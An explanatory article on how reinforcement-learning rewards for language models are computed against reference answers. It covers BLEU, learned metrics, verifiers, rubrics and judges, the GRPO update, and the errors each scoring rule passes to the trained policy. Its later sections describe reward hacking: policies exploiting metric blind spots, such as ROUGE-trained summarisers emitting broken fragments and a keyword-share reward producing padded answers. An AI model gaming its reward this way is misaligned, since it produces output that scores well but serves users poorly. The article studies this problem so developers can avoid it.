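# Rewards scored against reference answers and the errors they inherit

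## What references, metrics and rewards are

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, a program gives the answer a numerical score, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score is the *reward*. Developers often compute it by comparing the model's answer, called the *candidate*, with a *reference*, which is an answer, translation, summary or answer key that a person or a stronger model wrote beforehand. For an arithmetic problem, the reference may be a single number. For a translation, it is another translation of the same text. A reward that depends on comparing the candidate with a reference, or with something derived from one, is a *reference-anchored reward*.

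Researchers in machine translation and summarization have scored outputs against references for over twenty years, at first to compare systems and later also to train them. They have collected much evidence on where these scores disagree with human judgement.

### Why researchers score against references

Each input to a translation system has a large and usually unknown set of correct translations (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021, *Experts, Errors, and Context*). Researchers still treat the judgement of people who read both languages as the standard, but people are slow and expensive. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, estimate that a detailed error analysis can cost up to about ten times as much per passage as asking for one overall score, partly because trained experts can charge twice as much as other bilingual raters. A team that changes its system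 every day cannot pay for that every day. Instead, a translator can translate the test set once to produce references, and a program can then score any number of candidate translations against them in seconds.

Counting shared words was also attractive because it is repeatable. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) describes a test in which ten annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a single translation averaged 15.57 points. A program that counts shared words may give a bad score, but it gives every research group the same score for the same two texts.

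Researchers call such a scoring program a *metric*. *Surface metrics*, such as BLEU, ROUGE and chrF, count the words or runs of characters that the candidate shares with the reference. *Learned metrics*, such as COMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained to predict the rating a person would give. The 2022 version of COMET, for instance, was trained on several years of human scores. A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose model prompted to grade the candidate. BERTScore and YiSi-1 don't fit neatly into any of these categories. They compare a neural network's numerical representations of words, so a synonym can earn credit, but they aren't trained on ratings. Some learned metrics and judges can also work without a reference, using only the source text and the candidate, which translation researchers call *quality estimation*.

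For the 2025 round of WMT, the field's yearly evaluation campaign, professional translators wrote the references from scratch in 14 of 16 language pairs (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). For 2026, WMT (2026) announced references that were machine translations, which either people had corrected or a program had selected and reviewed. A machine output used in place of a human reference is called a *pseudo-reference*.

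### How people rate translations

WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation, ran its first shared task in 2006, when it was a workshop. Its organisers hand out documents that the competing systems have not seen, research groups and companies submit translations, and human raters score them. Since 2008, a companion task has collected metric scores for the same translations and compared them with the human ratings. The data are large for human evaluation. *In the Blind*, a 2026 paper on building pseudo-references, recomputed figures from the public release and reports 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems in that year's human evaluation.

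WMT has changed its rating method several times, and two protocols matter for the recent results. In Freitag and colleagues' version of *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), professional translators highlight every error in the candidate, name its type and label it minor or major. A minor error counts as 1 point and a major error as 5, except that a minor punctuation error counts as 0.1 and a passage too garbled to analyse counts as 25. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with an ability to tell systems apart.

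A sum of error points grows with the length of the text. A paragraph with two major errors loses 10 points, and the same paragraph printed twice loses 20, although the translation is no worse. Kocmi and colleagues designed *Error Span Annotation* (ESA) partly to avoid this. The rater still highlights errors and labels them minor or major, but skips the error types, and then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100 while looking at the highlighted errors. One of their examples is a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that uses the verb for entering data into a form. The German verb is split into two parts in the sentence, so the rater highlighted one mistake in two places. A points formula would have penalized the mistake twice, whereas the rater scored the sentence as a whole and gave it 70.

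To test whether the cheaper protocol, ESA, gives the same results, the team re-rated twelve systems and one human translation from English into German. ESA put 94.9% of the 78 pairs in the same order as WMT's original MQM ratings, and a new round of MQM with different raters agreed equally often. But the new MQM raters marked an average of 0.53 errors per passage, while the original raters had marked 3.37. Human ratings seem much more consistent about which of two systems is better than about how good either one is.

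It also matters who does the rating. When Freitag and colleagues had professionals re-rate WMT's 2020 translations under MQM, one human translation into German rose from last place among ten to third. Most automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than WMT's own human scores did. A metric that disagrees with "human judgement" may be disagreeing with hurried or inexpert judgement, so older evaluations of metrics deserve some suspicion.

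### How researchers grade a metric

A metric can agree with human raters at two levels. *System-level agreement* means that the metric's scores, averaged over all of each system's outputs, rank the systems in the same order as the raters' average scores do. *Segment-level agreement* means that the metric matches raters' preferences between individual outputs, for example by giving the highest score to the translation of a passage that people prefer.

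A metric can do well at one level and badly at the other. The invented scores below are for three systems that each translate the same three texts. Each cell gives the raters' score, then the metric's.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 90 / 90 | 70 / 50 | 50 / 10 |
| Text 2 | 80 / 60 | 75 / 65 | 70 / 70 |
| Text 3 | 85 / 60 | 80 / 65 | 75 / 70 |
| Average | 85 / 70 | 75 / 60 | 65 / 50 |

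Both sets of averages put A first, B second and C third, so the system-level agreement is perfect. But each text has three pairs of candidates to compare, and in six of the nine pairs, all those on texts 2 and 3, the metric gives the worse translation the higher score. The averages still agree because the margins on text 1 are wide enough to outweigh these errors.

Real metrics are less extreme, but they agree only modestly with human raters on individual segments. *DiffScore* (2026) lists Kendall correlations for WMT's 2019 translations into English. Each correlation is the share of pairs of translations that the metric orders as the raters did, minus the share that it orders the other way. The average over seven language pairs is 0.219 for BLEU, 0.196 for one version of ROUGE and 0.343 for BERTScore. Leaving ties aside, 0.219 means that BLEU agrees with the raters on about 61% of pairs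 of translations, compared with 50% by chance.

In the 2025 campaign, different tools did best at the two levels. Lavie and colleagues measured system-level agreement with a score that reflects both which system comes out ahead and how certain the lead is. At the segment level, they counted how often a metric and a rater agreed on which of two translations of a passage was better, or that they were equally good. Where references were available, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which judged without using them, had the highest system-level score, 0.849, but scored only 0.489 on segments. The surface metric chrF, which counts shared characters, scored lower on systems, at 0.789, but higher on segments, at 0.554. The organisers had no firm explanation, but they noted that the passages were longer than in earlier years and that they had deliberately picked difficult ones.

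The result did not hold a year later. In the 2026 figures that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, Gemini 3.6 Flash, judging without references, beats chrF on both segments (0.736 to 0.601) and systems (0.924 to 0.890). WMT changed the segment-level measure, the languages and the references between the two years, so their numbers are not directly comparable. It would be rash to quote any metric's grade without its year and test set.

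### From a score to a reward

A metric used to compare finished systems can also influence how they are built. For example, some teams at WMT in 2025 used metrics to choose among their own systems' outputs. The organisers warned in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that a ranking by automatic metrics might favour those teams, and said that the human ranking would replace it. Reinforcement learning goes further by using the score to change the model itself.

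Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method that made ChatGPT possible, in which the reward comes from a second model that has learned people's preferences. The newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, mostly does without that second model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) writes its reward as V(x, y, y\*), where x is the prompt, y the candidate and y\* the reference, which may be an answer key or a set of tests for a computer program. V is the *verifier*, also called an *answer checker* when the reference is an answer. An answer checker is a program or model that decides whether the candidate's answer is equivalent to the reference answer. V returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A translation metric can replace V, giving a graded score instead of a 1 or a 0.

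Many of the experiments in this area use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, the verifier scores each, and the algorithm works out how each answer did relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the reference answer to a sum is 36 and the policy's four attempts are 36, 32, 40 and 63. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four attempts were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing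 from that prompt.

A metric's segment-level agreement matters more directly in training than its system-level agreement, because GRPO compares candidates only with others for the same prompt. If the three translations of text 2 in the table came from a single policy, and the metric supplied the rewards of 60, 65 and 70, the advantages would be −1.22, 0 and +1.22, and the update would favour the translation that the raters liked least. Text 3 gives the same result. On text 1 the metric was right by a margin of 80 points, but the advantages are still only +1.22, 0 and −1.22, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the margin. A metric that ranked the three systems perfectly would therefore push this policy the wrong way on two texts out of three. A variant, Dr. GRPO, also compares candidates only within a prompt but leaves out the division, so the wide margin on text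 1 would count for more than the two small errors.

"Reference" can also describe a *reference model*, a language model that is typically a frozen copy of the policy from before training began. The full GRPO formula usually contains a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from this model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that its purpose is to limit how much the trained model can deviate. Both kinds of reference can appear within a few lines of each other. The appendix of *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines a reward of 1 for a response equivalent to the known answer and then adds a KL penalty "to a reference model". The reference model is used only for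 the penalty, not to judge whether a response is correct. From here on, "reference" by itself always means the answer.

Critics of reference-anchored rewards say that they penalize valid answers that differ from the reference, pass the reference's mistakes on to the policy, and limit the policy to the quality of the reference's writer, human or model, even when it could do better. One remedy is to use several references, but it is unclear whether this widens the range of answers that score well by enough to justify the cost. Another is to drop the reference and score the candidate from the input alone, which may improve quality or may instead teach the policy to exploit the scorer.

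## How a reference answer is turned into a reward

Each criticism applies more or less strongly depending on how the developer turns the comparison with the reference answer into a number. Published methods do this in at least six ways, from counting shared words to having a language model judge which text is better. The methods differ most in which answer would earn the highest reward.

One invented example will serve for all six. The reference is "The minister resigned on Monday after the vote", and the policy has written two candidates:

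- Candidate A: "Following the vote, the minister stepped down on Monday"
- Candidate B: "The minister resigned on Sunday after the vote"

Candidate A is correct, and candidate B gets the day wrong. In a GRPO group of only two candidates, the one with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however small the difference in reward. A rule that scores B even slightly above A therefore trains the policy towards the wrong day.

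### Surface overlap

*BLEU* (Papineni et al., 2002) starts from the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation. It measures closeness by counting *n-grams*, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For each n, the precision pₙ is the share of the candidate translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with each n-gram counted at most as often as it occurs there. This cap gives the candidate "the the the the the the the" a p₁ of 2/7 instead of 7/7 against a reference that contains "the" twice.

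BLEU then combines the precisions for n = 1 up to some maximum N:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The bracket with its exponent is the geometric mean of the precisions. BP is the *brevity penalty*, which stops a very short candidate such as "of the" from earning a perfect score. If the candidate has c words and the reference r words, BP is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

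The counts for the example, ignoring capitals and the comma and stopping at N = 2, are as follows.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 6 of 9 (the, vote, the, minister, on, Monday) | 7 of 8 (all but Sunday) |
| Matching two-word sequences | 3 of 8 (the vote, the minister, on Monday) | 5 of 7 (all but "on Sunday" and "Sunday after") |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | √(6/9 × 3/8) = 0.50 | √(7/8 × 5/7) ≈ 0.79 |

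The wrong candidate, B, scores much higher than A. "Sunday" and "stepped" each count as one unmatched word, although only "Sunday" changes the facts. ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate, ranks them in the same order because B contains seven of the reference's eight words and A contains six.

The standard version of BLEU uses N = 4, which gives A a score of zero and B a score of 0.50. A shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so p₃ is zero, and so is the whole product. Papineni and colleagues knew that the geometric mean was this harsh, but they designed BLEU to score a whole test set at once, where a precision of zero should be extremely rare. They also warned that scores on individual sentences would often differ from human judgements, and expected the differences to cancel out over many sentences. A reward scores one answer at a time, so it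 depends on the individual scores they warned about.

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, nevertheless used BLEU directly as a GRPO reward for general instructions, and it worked well enough to be a serious option. They added *smoothing*, which keeps the score above zero when the longer sequences don't match. Their task also gives BLEU more text to compare than a single sentence does, and in a long answer, correct facts and requested formatting can supply many of the matching words. In one example, a user asks for the world's population in 2000 in Ukrainian and in English. The response that people preferred scored 0.18 and the other 0.10, partly because the preferred one contained the figure 6.1 and labels for both languages. But on mathematics, BLEU agreed poorly with people's preferences, which the researchers attributed to the many ways of writing the same expression.

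In practice, an answer must copy the reference to get a perfect BLEU score. Even a professional-quality human translation scores far lower. One of the human translators whom Papineni and colleagues tested scored only 0.2571 against two references on about 500 sentences.

### Similarity from a learned metric

With a learned metric such as COMET, the reward is r = f(s, y, y\*), where s is the source text, y the candidate and y\* the reference. Some metrics leave out s. The function f is a neural network trained on past human ratings, so it has no short formula and nobody can calculate it by hand for a pair of sentences.

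BERTScore involves no ratings. A language model turns each word, in its context, into a list of numbers called a *vector*. The program pairs each word in one text with the word in the other whose vector is most similar, and averages the similarities. "Stepped down" should be close to "resigned", so A would lose much less than it does under BLEU. But "Sunday" and "Monday" also appear in much the same contexts and probably have similar vectors, so B may lose little as well. Similarity scores of this kind generally penalize differences lightly, including the ones that matter.

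A metric trained on ratings could do better here if its training data contained enough wrong dates that raters had marked as serious. A developer would have to run a particular metric, ideally on many such pairs, to check whether it puts A first. A copy of the reference gets the maximum score under BERTScore, but not necessarily under a metric trained on ratings, which gives its highest score to the text it predicts people would rate highest.

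### A check for equivalence

If the question has a definite answer, a program can extract the candidate's final answer, ignore the rest of the text, and compare that answer with the answer key. The simplest version requires the two strings to be identical. Mathematical checkers also accept equivalent forms, such as "1.6" when the key is 8/5.

In the example, the reward depends on what counts as the answer. If the question is "On which day did the minister resign?" and the reference answer is "Monday", a simple program accepts the day in A and rejects the day in B. If the reference answer is the whole sentence, an exact match gives both candidates 0, and the policy learns nothing from the pair.

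A *generative verifier* is a language model that makes the comparison instead. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, instruct the policy to reason first and to put its conclusion on the last line. The verifier receives the question, the reference and only that last line, and has to output a single 1 or 0. This gives two possible rewards. The binary reward is the digit itself. The *soft* reward uses the probabilities that the verifier assigned to the two digits before choosing one:

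r = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1))

Suppose the verifier gives A a probability of 0.9 for "1" and 0.1 for "0", and gives B the reverse. The soft rewards are 0.9 and 0.1. The binary rewards will usually be 1 and 0, but each will be wrong one time in ten because the verifier samples its digit. The soft reward removes this randomness and allows intermediate values for doubtful cases.

A large verifier takes a lot of compute to run on every training answer, so Su and colleagues built a small one. A policy with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) wrote four answers to each of 40,000 exam questions while it was being trained. A model with 72 billion parameters labelled these 160,000 answers as matching the reference or not, and the team trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on the labels. They then trained new policies using each verifier with each of three reinforcement learning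 algorithms. In all six combinations, the soft reward gave higher accuracy than the binary one, by 1.5 to 5.3 percentage points. The training questions were originally multiple-choice, with expert-written answers, so their references were short and fairly clear-cut.

Any final line that the verifier accepts as equivalent gets full reward, whatever its wording, even if the reasoning above it is wrong or differs from what the reference's writer had in mind. Developers sometimes add terms to the reward that depend on the reference's form. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, compared their method with a verifier-based reward that, following earlier work, subtracted up to 0.5 when the answer's length differed from the reference's. Under that reward, A could be accepted as equivalent and still lose some reward for being longer than the reference.

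### The probability of the reference

Zhou and colleagues' own method, VeriFree, does without a verifier and never scores the candidate's answer at all. The policy writes its reasoning, z, in response to the question, x. A program then throws away whatever answer the policy would have given, puts the reference y\* in its place, and reads off the probability that the policy assigns to y\* at that point:

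R = π(y\* | x, z)

Here π(y\* | x, z) stands for the policy's probability of writing y\* after seeing x and z.

Assume that exactly one string is correct, so a verifier gives 1 when the policy writes that string and 0 otherwise. If the policy has a 30% chance of writing it after a certain piece of reasoning, then sampling many answers and checking each would give an average reward of about 0.3. VeriFree computes this probability directly from the policy instead of estimating it from samples. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting training signal is the same on average as the verifier's and no noisier.

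The update has two parts. The first makes a piece of reasoning more probable if its R is above the average for the other attempts at the same question. The second trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, with a weight equal to R. Two earlier methods fixed this weight at 1. Zhou and colleagues explain the danger with a sum whose correct answer is 6. If the reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples", a fixed weight still trains the policy to write 6 after it, which teaches the policy to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. VeriFree gives this example a small weight because a policy that has just arrived at 7 is unlikely to write 6.

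The method's weakness is that it assumes a single correct string. "1.6" and "8/5" are both right, but any probability the policy assigns to one can't go to the other. The team limited the problem by keeping only references shorter than seven *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a language model writes one at a time. They also collected equivalent correct answers to a set of mathematics problems and compared training with and without them. Including the equivalents helped only slightly, which suggests that the assumption does little harm for short mathematical answers. The test doesn't show what would happen with sentences, which people can reword in far more ways.

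*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to longer references by taking the mean of the token probabilities. VeriFree multiplies them, so one unlikely token can make the result very small. In *RLPR*'s illustration, a three-token reference has one token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05, while the other two stay at 0.7 and 0.9. This makes the product five times larger but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55.

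The table below applies both versions to the minister example, using invented probabilities. In the top row, the policy's reasoning reaches the correct day for the resignation, Monday, and in the bottom row it reaches Sunday. Each word counts as one token.

| Reasoning | The | minister | resigned | on | Monday | after | the | vote | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds Monday | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.038 | 0.71 |
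| Finds Sunday | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.61 |

Both versions rank the correct reasoning first. The product gives it a reward of only 0.038, because the policy would usually have chosen other words, such as "stepped down". The mean penalizes the difference in wording less, since a low probability for "resigned" lowers only one of eight terms. But it also penalizes the wrong day less, for the same reason. Under the mean, reasoning that reaches Sunday gets about 85% of the reward for reasoning that reaches Monday, compared with about 6% under the product. In longer references, a single decisive word would affect the mean even less.

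Candidates A and B themselves have no effect on either reward. If the policy wrote both after the same reasoning, both would receive the same reward, even though one gives the wrong day. The method relies on the answer following from the reasoning.

The mean seems to be the better choice for these tasks. When Yu and colleagues replaced it with the product, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%. Because some references are easy to guess from the question alone, they also subtract a baseline, r′, which is the same mean computed without any reasoning. The final reward is r − r′, with negative values set to zero. Under GRPO, subtracting the same number from every candidate's reward changes nothing, because the algorithm subtracts the group's mean anyway. The baseline therefore matters only through the cut-off at zero, which gives the same reward to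 all reasoning that makes the reference no more likely than it is without reasoning. Leaving the baseline out lowered the TheoremQA score to 52.7%.

The perfect output under both methods is a piece of reasoning after which the policy is certain to write the reference word for word.

### A checklist drawn from the reference

A developer can also break the reference into points and check whether the candidate answer contains each one. The two main versions of this method differ in who or what does the checking.

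Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, use ordinary program code, in a method they call RLVRR. Before training starts, a language model reads the question and lists the key points that an answer must address. It then picks out keywords from the reference for each point, each one or two words long. On average these make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a program searches the candidate for the same keywords and notes them in the order in which they occur. The score for each key point is

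length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword list

and the content reward is the average over the key points. The *longest common subsequence* is the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both lists, allowing gaps. The denominator matters because a candidate that repeats keywords makes its own list longer and lowers its score. When Jiang and colleagues instead rewarded the plain share of keywords present, the policy wrote excessively long answers to catch more of them, and its average on five benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

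In the example, the ranking depends on how the language model groups the keywords into key points. Suppose it lists two points: what happened ("minister", "resigned") and when ("Monday", "vote"). Candidate A contains "minister" but not "resigned", so it gets 1/2 on the first point. It contains both "Monday" and "vote", but in the opposite order, so the longest common subsequence is one keyword long and it gets 1/2 again. B gets 2/2 for what happened and 1/2 for when. The content rewards are 0.50 for A and 0.75 for B, so the wrong candidate scores higher, as it does under BLEU. If the model instead makes "Monday" and "vote" separate points, A gets 1/2, 1 and 1, an average of 0.83, and B gets 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67, which reverses the ranking.

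RLVRR adds a style reward. The language model, instructed to ignore factual content, reads the reference and writes three to six short Python functions that test for features such as a similar length, a similar number of paragraphs, or the use of headings and lists. The functions have weights that add up to 1, and the style reward is the total weight of the tests the candidate passes. Both A and B are single sentences of about the right length, so both would probably pass every test. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards, so the highest-scoring answer has the reference's keywords in the same order and roughly the same layout.

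Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, leave the checking to a language model, which can recognize a point in different words. For each question, a strong model reads the reference and writes a *rubric* of 7 to 20 criteria, each of which makes sense on its own. A judge model then decides whether the candidate meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

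Essential rubric criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfalls", which describe mistakes, have a weight of 0.9 and count as met when the candidate avoids the mistake. An ordinary answer checker is a rubric with a single criterion.

A short rubric for the example could contain "says that the minister resigned" (essential), "gives Monday as the day" (essential), "places the resignation after the vote" (important) and "avoids adding a cause that the source does not give" (pitfall). A meets all four and gets 1.00. B gives the wrong day and gets 2.6/3.6, or 0.72. A now correctly scores higher than B, but B still gets most of the reward despite its factual error. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this *compensation*: a response that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. A developer can avoid the fixed sum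 by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single overall rating. That version worked best overall for Gunjal and colleagues, but the developer can no longer see exactly how the judge weighed the wrong day against the other criteria.

The reference determines what counts as correct even though it doesn't appear in the reward formula. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tells the model that writes the checklist to confirm that the reference satisfies every essential item, and to treat any item the reference fails as an error in the checklist. This catches badly written items, but it would also remove a correct item if the reference were wrong on that point.

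### A judge that sees the reference

The remaining option is to show a language model the reference and ask for an overall verdict on the candidate answer. Gunjal and colleagues tested a simple version of this as a baseline. The model compares the candidate with the reference and rates it from 1 to 10, and the program rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. A policy trained this way scored 31.7% on HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations, while one trained on rubrics written from the references scored 35.9%. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which may have favoured the policy trained on rubrics.

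A reference helps a judge much more when the prompt explains how to use it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models to choose between two outputs and compared their choices with people's. With the team's own prompt and no reference, the judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time. Agreement was 74.0% with an earlier prompt that supplied a reference but gave little guidance on using it. It rose to 77.7% with RefMatch, a prompt that has the judge pick the output more similar to the reference, and to 79.1% with RefEval, which has the judge check facts against the reference and compare how closely each output matches it. For training, the team turned the judge's choices into pairs of a preferred and a rejected output rather than into numerical rewards.

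Under RefEval, a competent judge should prefer A, because the reference shows that B has the wrong day. RefMatch is riskier because B has seven of the reference's eight words in the same places, so a judge that follows the instruction literally could reasonably call B more similar. RefEval has its own bias, since its instructions are to discourage content that goes beyond the reference.

A judge can also treat the reference as something to beat. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a companion chatbot for emotional conversations, where no single reply is correct. Their judge model compares the policy's reply with a reference reply, and the empathy reward is

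r = 1 if the judge considers the candidate more likely than the reference to be an ideal reply, and 0 otherwise

A copy of the reference earns nothing under this rule, and every reply that the judge places above the reference gets the same full reward, however much better it is. The researchers deliberately chose mediocre references. A stronger model wrote replies at five levels of quality, and they used those at the middle level. A very good reference would be a problem. In the minister example, A is only as good as the reference and B is worse, so both would probably get 0 and the policy would learn nothing. A graded version could instead use the judge's estimated probability that the candidate wins. A would then get about 0.5 and B much less, which would restore the difference between them.

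### Where each criticism applies

A is a valid alternative to the reference, so the example mostly tests whether these rewards penalize valid alternatives. BLEU and exact matching penalize A heavily, RLVRR does so under one grouping of the keywords, and a generative verifier or a rubric shouldn't penalize it at all. The rules that compare meaning therefore look better on this example.

That changes if the reference is wrong. Suppose the minister resigned on Monday but the reference has "Sunday", so that B now matches it exactly. BLEU with one- and two-word sequences gives B 1.00 and A 0.37. The generative verifier gives B close to 1 and A close to 0, and the rubric, which now requires Sunday, gives B 1.00 and A 0.72. The verifier, which was the most reliable of the three when the reference was right, now gives the true answer the lowest score. A scorer that tolerates different wording still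 can't detect a false fact in the reference without other information, such as the source text that some learned metrics read or a judge's own knowledge. RefEval's prompt makes it harder for a judge to use that knowledge because it describes the reference as factually correct.

The criticism that reference answers limit quality matters for translations and essays, but hardly for arithmetic problems, where no answer is better than the correct one. A text that is better than the reference gets a lower BLEU score than a copy of the reference, and a rubric gives no credit for merits it doesn't list. These are limits on the reward, and a policy may still improve in ways that the reward doesn't measure.

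| Rule | What it compares | Valid rewording | Mistake in the reference | Answer better than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE | Wording | Loses reward | Copying it earns the most | Loses reward |
| Learned metric | Meaning, as a network represents it | Loses little if the network recognizes it | Usually rewarded, though the source text may counteract it | May score higher |
| Exact match | Final answer | Gets 0 | Only the mistake earns 1 | Gets 0 unless the string is identical |
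| Generative verifier | Final answer | Full reward if recognized | The mistake earns full reward | No extra reward |
| VeriFree, RLPR | Wording of the final answer, given the reasoning | Lowers the reward, less so in RLPR | The policy learns to write it | Lowers the reward |
| RLVRR | Listed points, by keyword, and layout | Loses reward for each missing keyword | Can become a keyword | May fail the length or layout tests |
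| Rubric | Listed points, by meaning | Full reward if recognized | Can become a criterion | No extra reward for unlisted merits |
| Judge that compares with the reference | Overall preference | Little loss, unless the prompt asks for similarity | Depends on how far the judge trusts the reference | Can win, but RefEval discourages extra content |
| Judge that asks whether the candidate beats the reference | Overall preference | No reward for merely equalling the reference | A correct answer can win if the judge notices the mistake | Full reward |

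## What happens when a model is trained to score well against references

Most of what researchers know about BLEU, ROUGE and later metrics comes from scoring finished systems. Training uses the scores differently, so how well a metric evaluates systems only partly predicts how well it works as a reward. Some faults that distort a ranking of systems do no harm to a policy trained on the metric, while others can go unnoticed in evaluation and then ruin a policy within a few thousand updates.

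### Which of a metric's errors reach the policy

Suppose that a metric's score for candidate i has three parts:

rᵢ = qᵢ + b + eᵢ

Here qᵢ is the candidate's true quality, b is an error that the metric makes equally for every candidate in the group, and eᵢ is an error specific to that candidate. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward, which removes b:

rᵢ − r̄ = (qᵢ − q̄) + (eᵢ − ē)

Shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't change the standard deviation either, so b has no effect on the advantage.

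Several familiar complaints about metrics therefore don't matter in training. BLEU gives even good human translations low scores, but that is harmless as long as the better candidate still scores higher. A useful reward also doesn't need high system-level agreement. A metric that penalizes one system's style may rank that system below a worse one, but in GRPO all the candidates come from one policy, and if they share a style they also share the penalty.

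The harmful part is eᵢ, and segment-level agreement is the closest available measure of it. This agreement probably overstates how accurate a reward is during training, because evaluation campaigns compare outputs from different systems, while candidates from a single policy tend to be more alike and harder to tell apart.

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, made this argument against ROUGE several years before GRPO. They took 500 news articles, each with five summaries rated by crowd workers, and called a summary good if it was among the top two for its article and had an average rating of at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences, missed more than half of the good summaries, and only 41% of the summaries it picked out as good met the definition. BLEU and several other reference-based metrics did little better.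 The team also pointed out that a metric should order summaries at every level of quality, whereas a reward mainly has to separate the best from the rest. ROUGE-2 did this poorly, giving the top-rated summaries about the same average score as weaker ones.

Training can still work when the correlation is weak. If eᵢ is random, it raises the score of a bad candidate in one group and a good one in the next. Over thousands of prompts, these errors mostly cancel while the real differences in quality add up, so training still improves the policy, but more slowly. An error that recurs whenever a candidate has a certain feature doesn't cancel. If a metric always gives long answers three points too many, the policy learns to write long answers. A correlation coefficient combines both kinds of error, so a developer can't tell from it which kind a metric makes.

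### Why training finds a metric's blind spots

At a shared task, a metric scores the translations that competitors submit. In training, the policy generates new candidates at every step and the update makes the highest-scoring ones more probable, which selects for quality but also for whatever the metric overrates.

Suppose quality and error vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the highest-scoring of eight candidates raises the expected score by about 2.0 but the expected quality by only 1.0, and the other half of the gain is overrating. In this example, quality still improves however many candidates the policy writes, because large errors are no more common than large gains in quality.

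The outcome is worse if the metric overrates some kind of output by far more than any real difference in quality between candidates. A long enough search for high scores is then likely to end up at outputs of that kind. If no existing system writes them, a test set won't contain any, so the metric can correlate well with human ratings until someone trains a model on it.

### Early experiments with ROUGE and BLEURT

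Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used three training methods for a model that summarizes CNN and Daily Mail articles. The supervised version learned to predict each next word of the reference summary. The reinforcement learning version started from the supervised one and used ROUGE-L as the reward, reinforcing a sampled summary if it scored higher than the one the model produced by always choosing the most probable word. The third version combined the two objectives. Five raters scored each summary of 100 articles from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important points.

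| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the best ROUGE score was the least readable by a wide margin. Its summaries often ended in short, broken sentences. A summary of a Formula One race includes "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." A sentence in the reference also begins with "Lewis Hamilton has", so the fragment adds to the score. When the team tried ROUGE-2 instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

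Adding the supervised objective fixed the readability and kept part of the ROUGE gain, but it didn't make the summaries reliable. For the same race, the model trained on both objectives wrote that Jenson Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is fluent enough but false.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared ROUGE with a learned reward model, which uses no reference and predicts which summaries of a Reddit post people will prefer. They used *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model writes N summaries and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Raising N selects more strongly for high scores without changing the model. As N rose, the quality of the chosen summaries, as judged by people, peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model.

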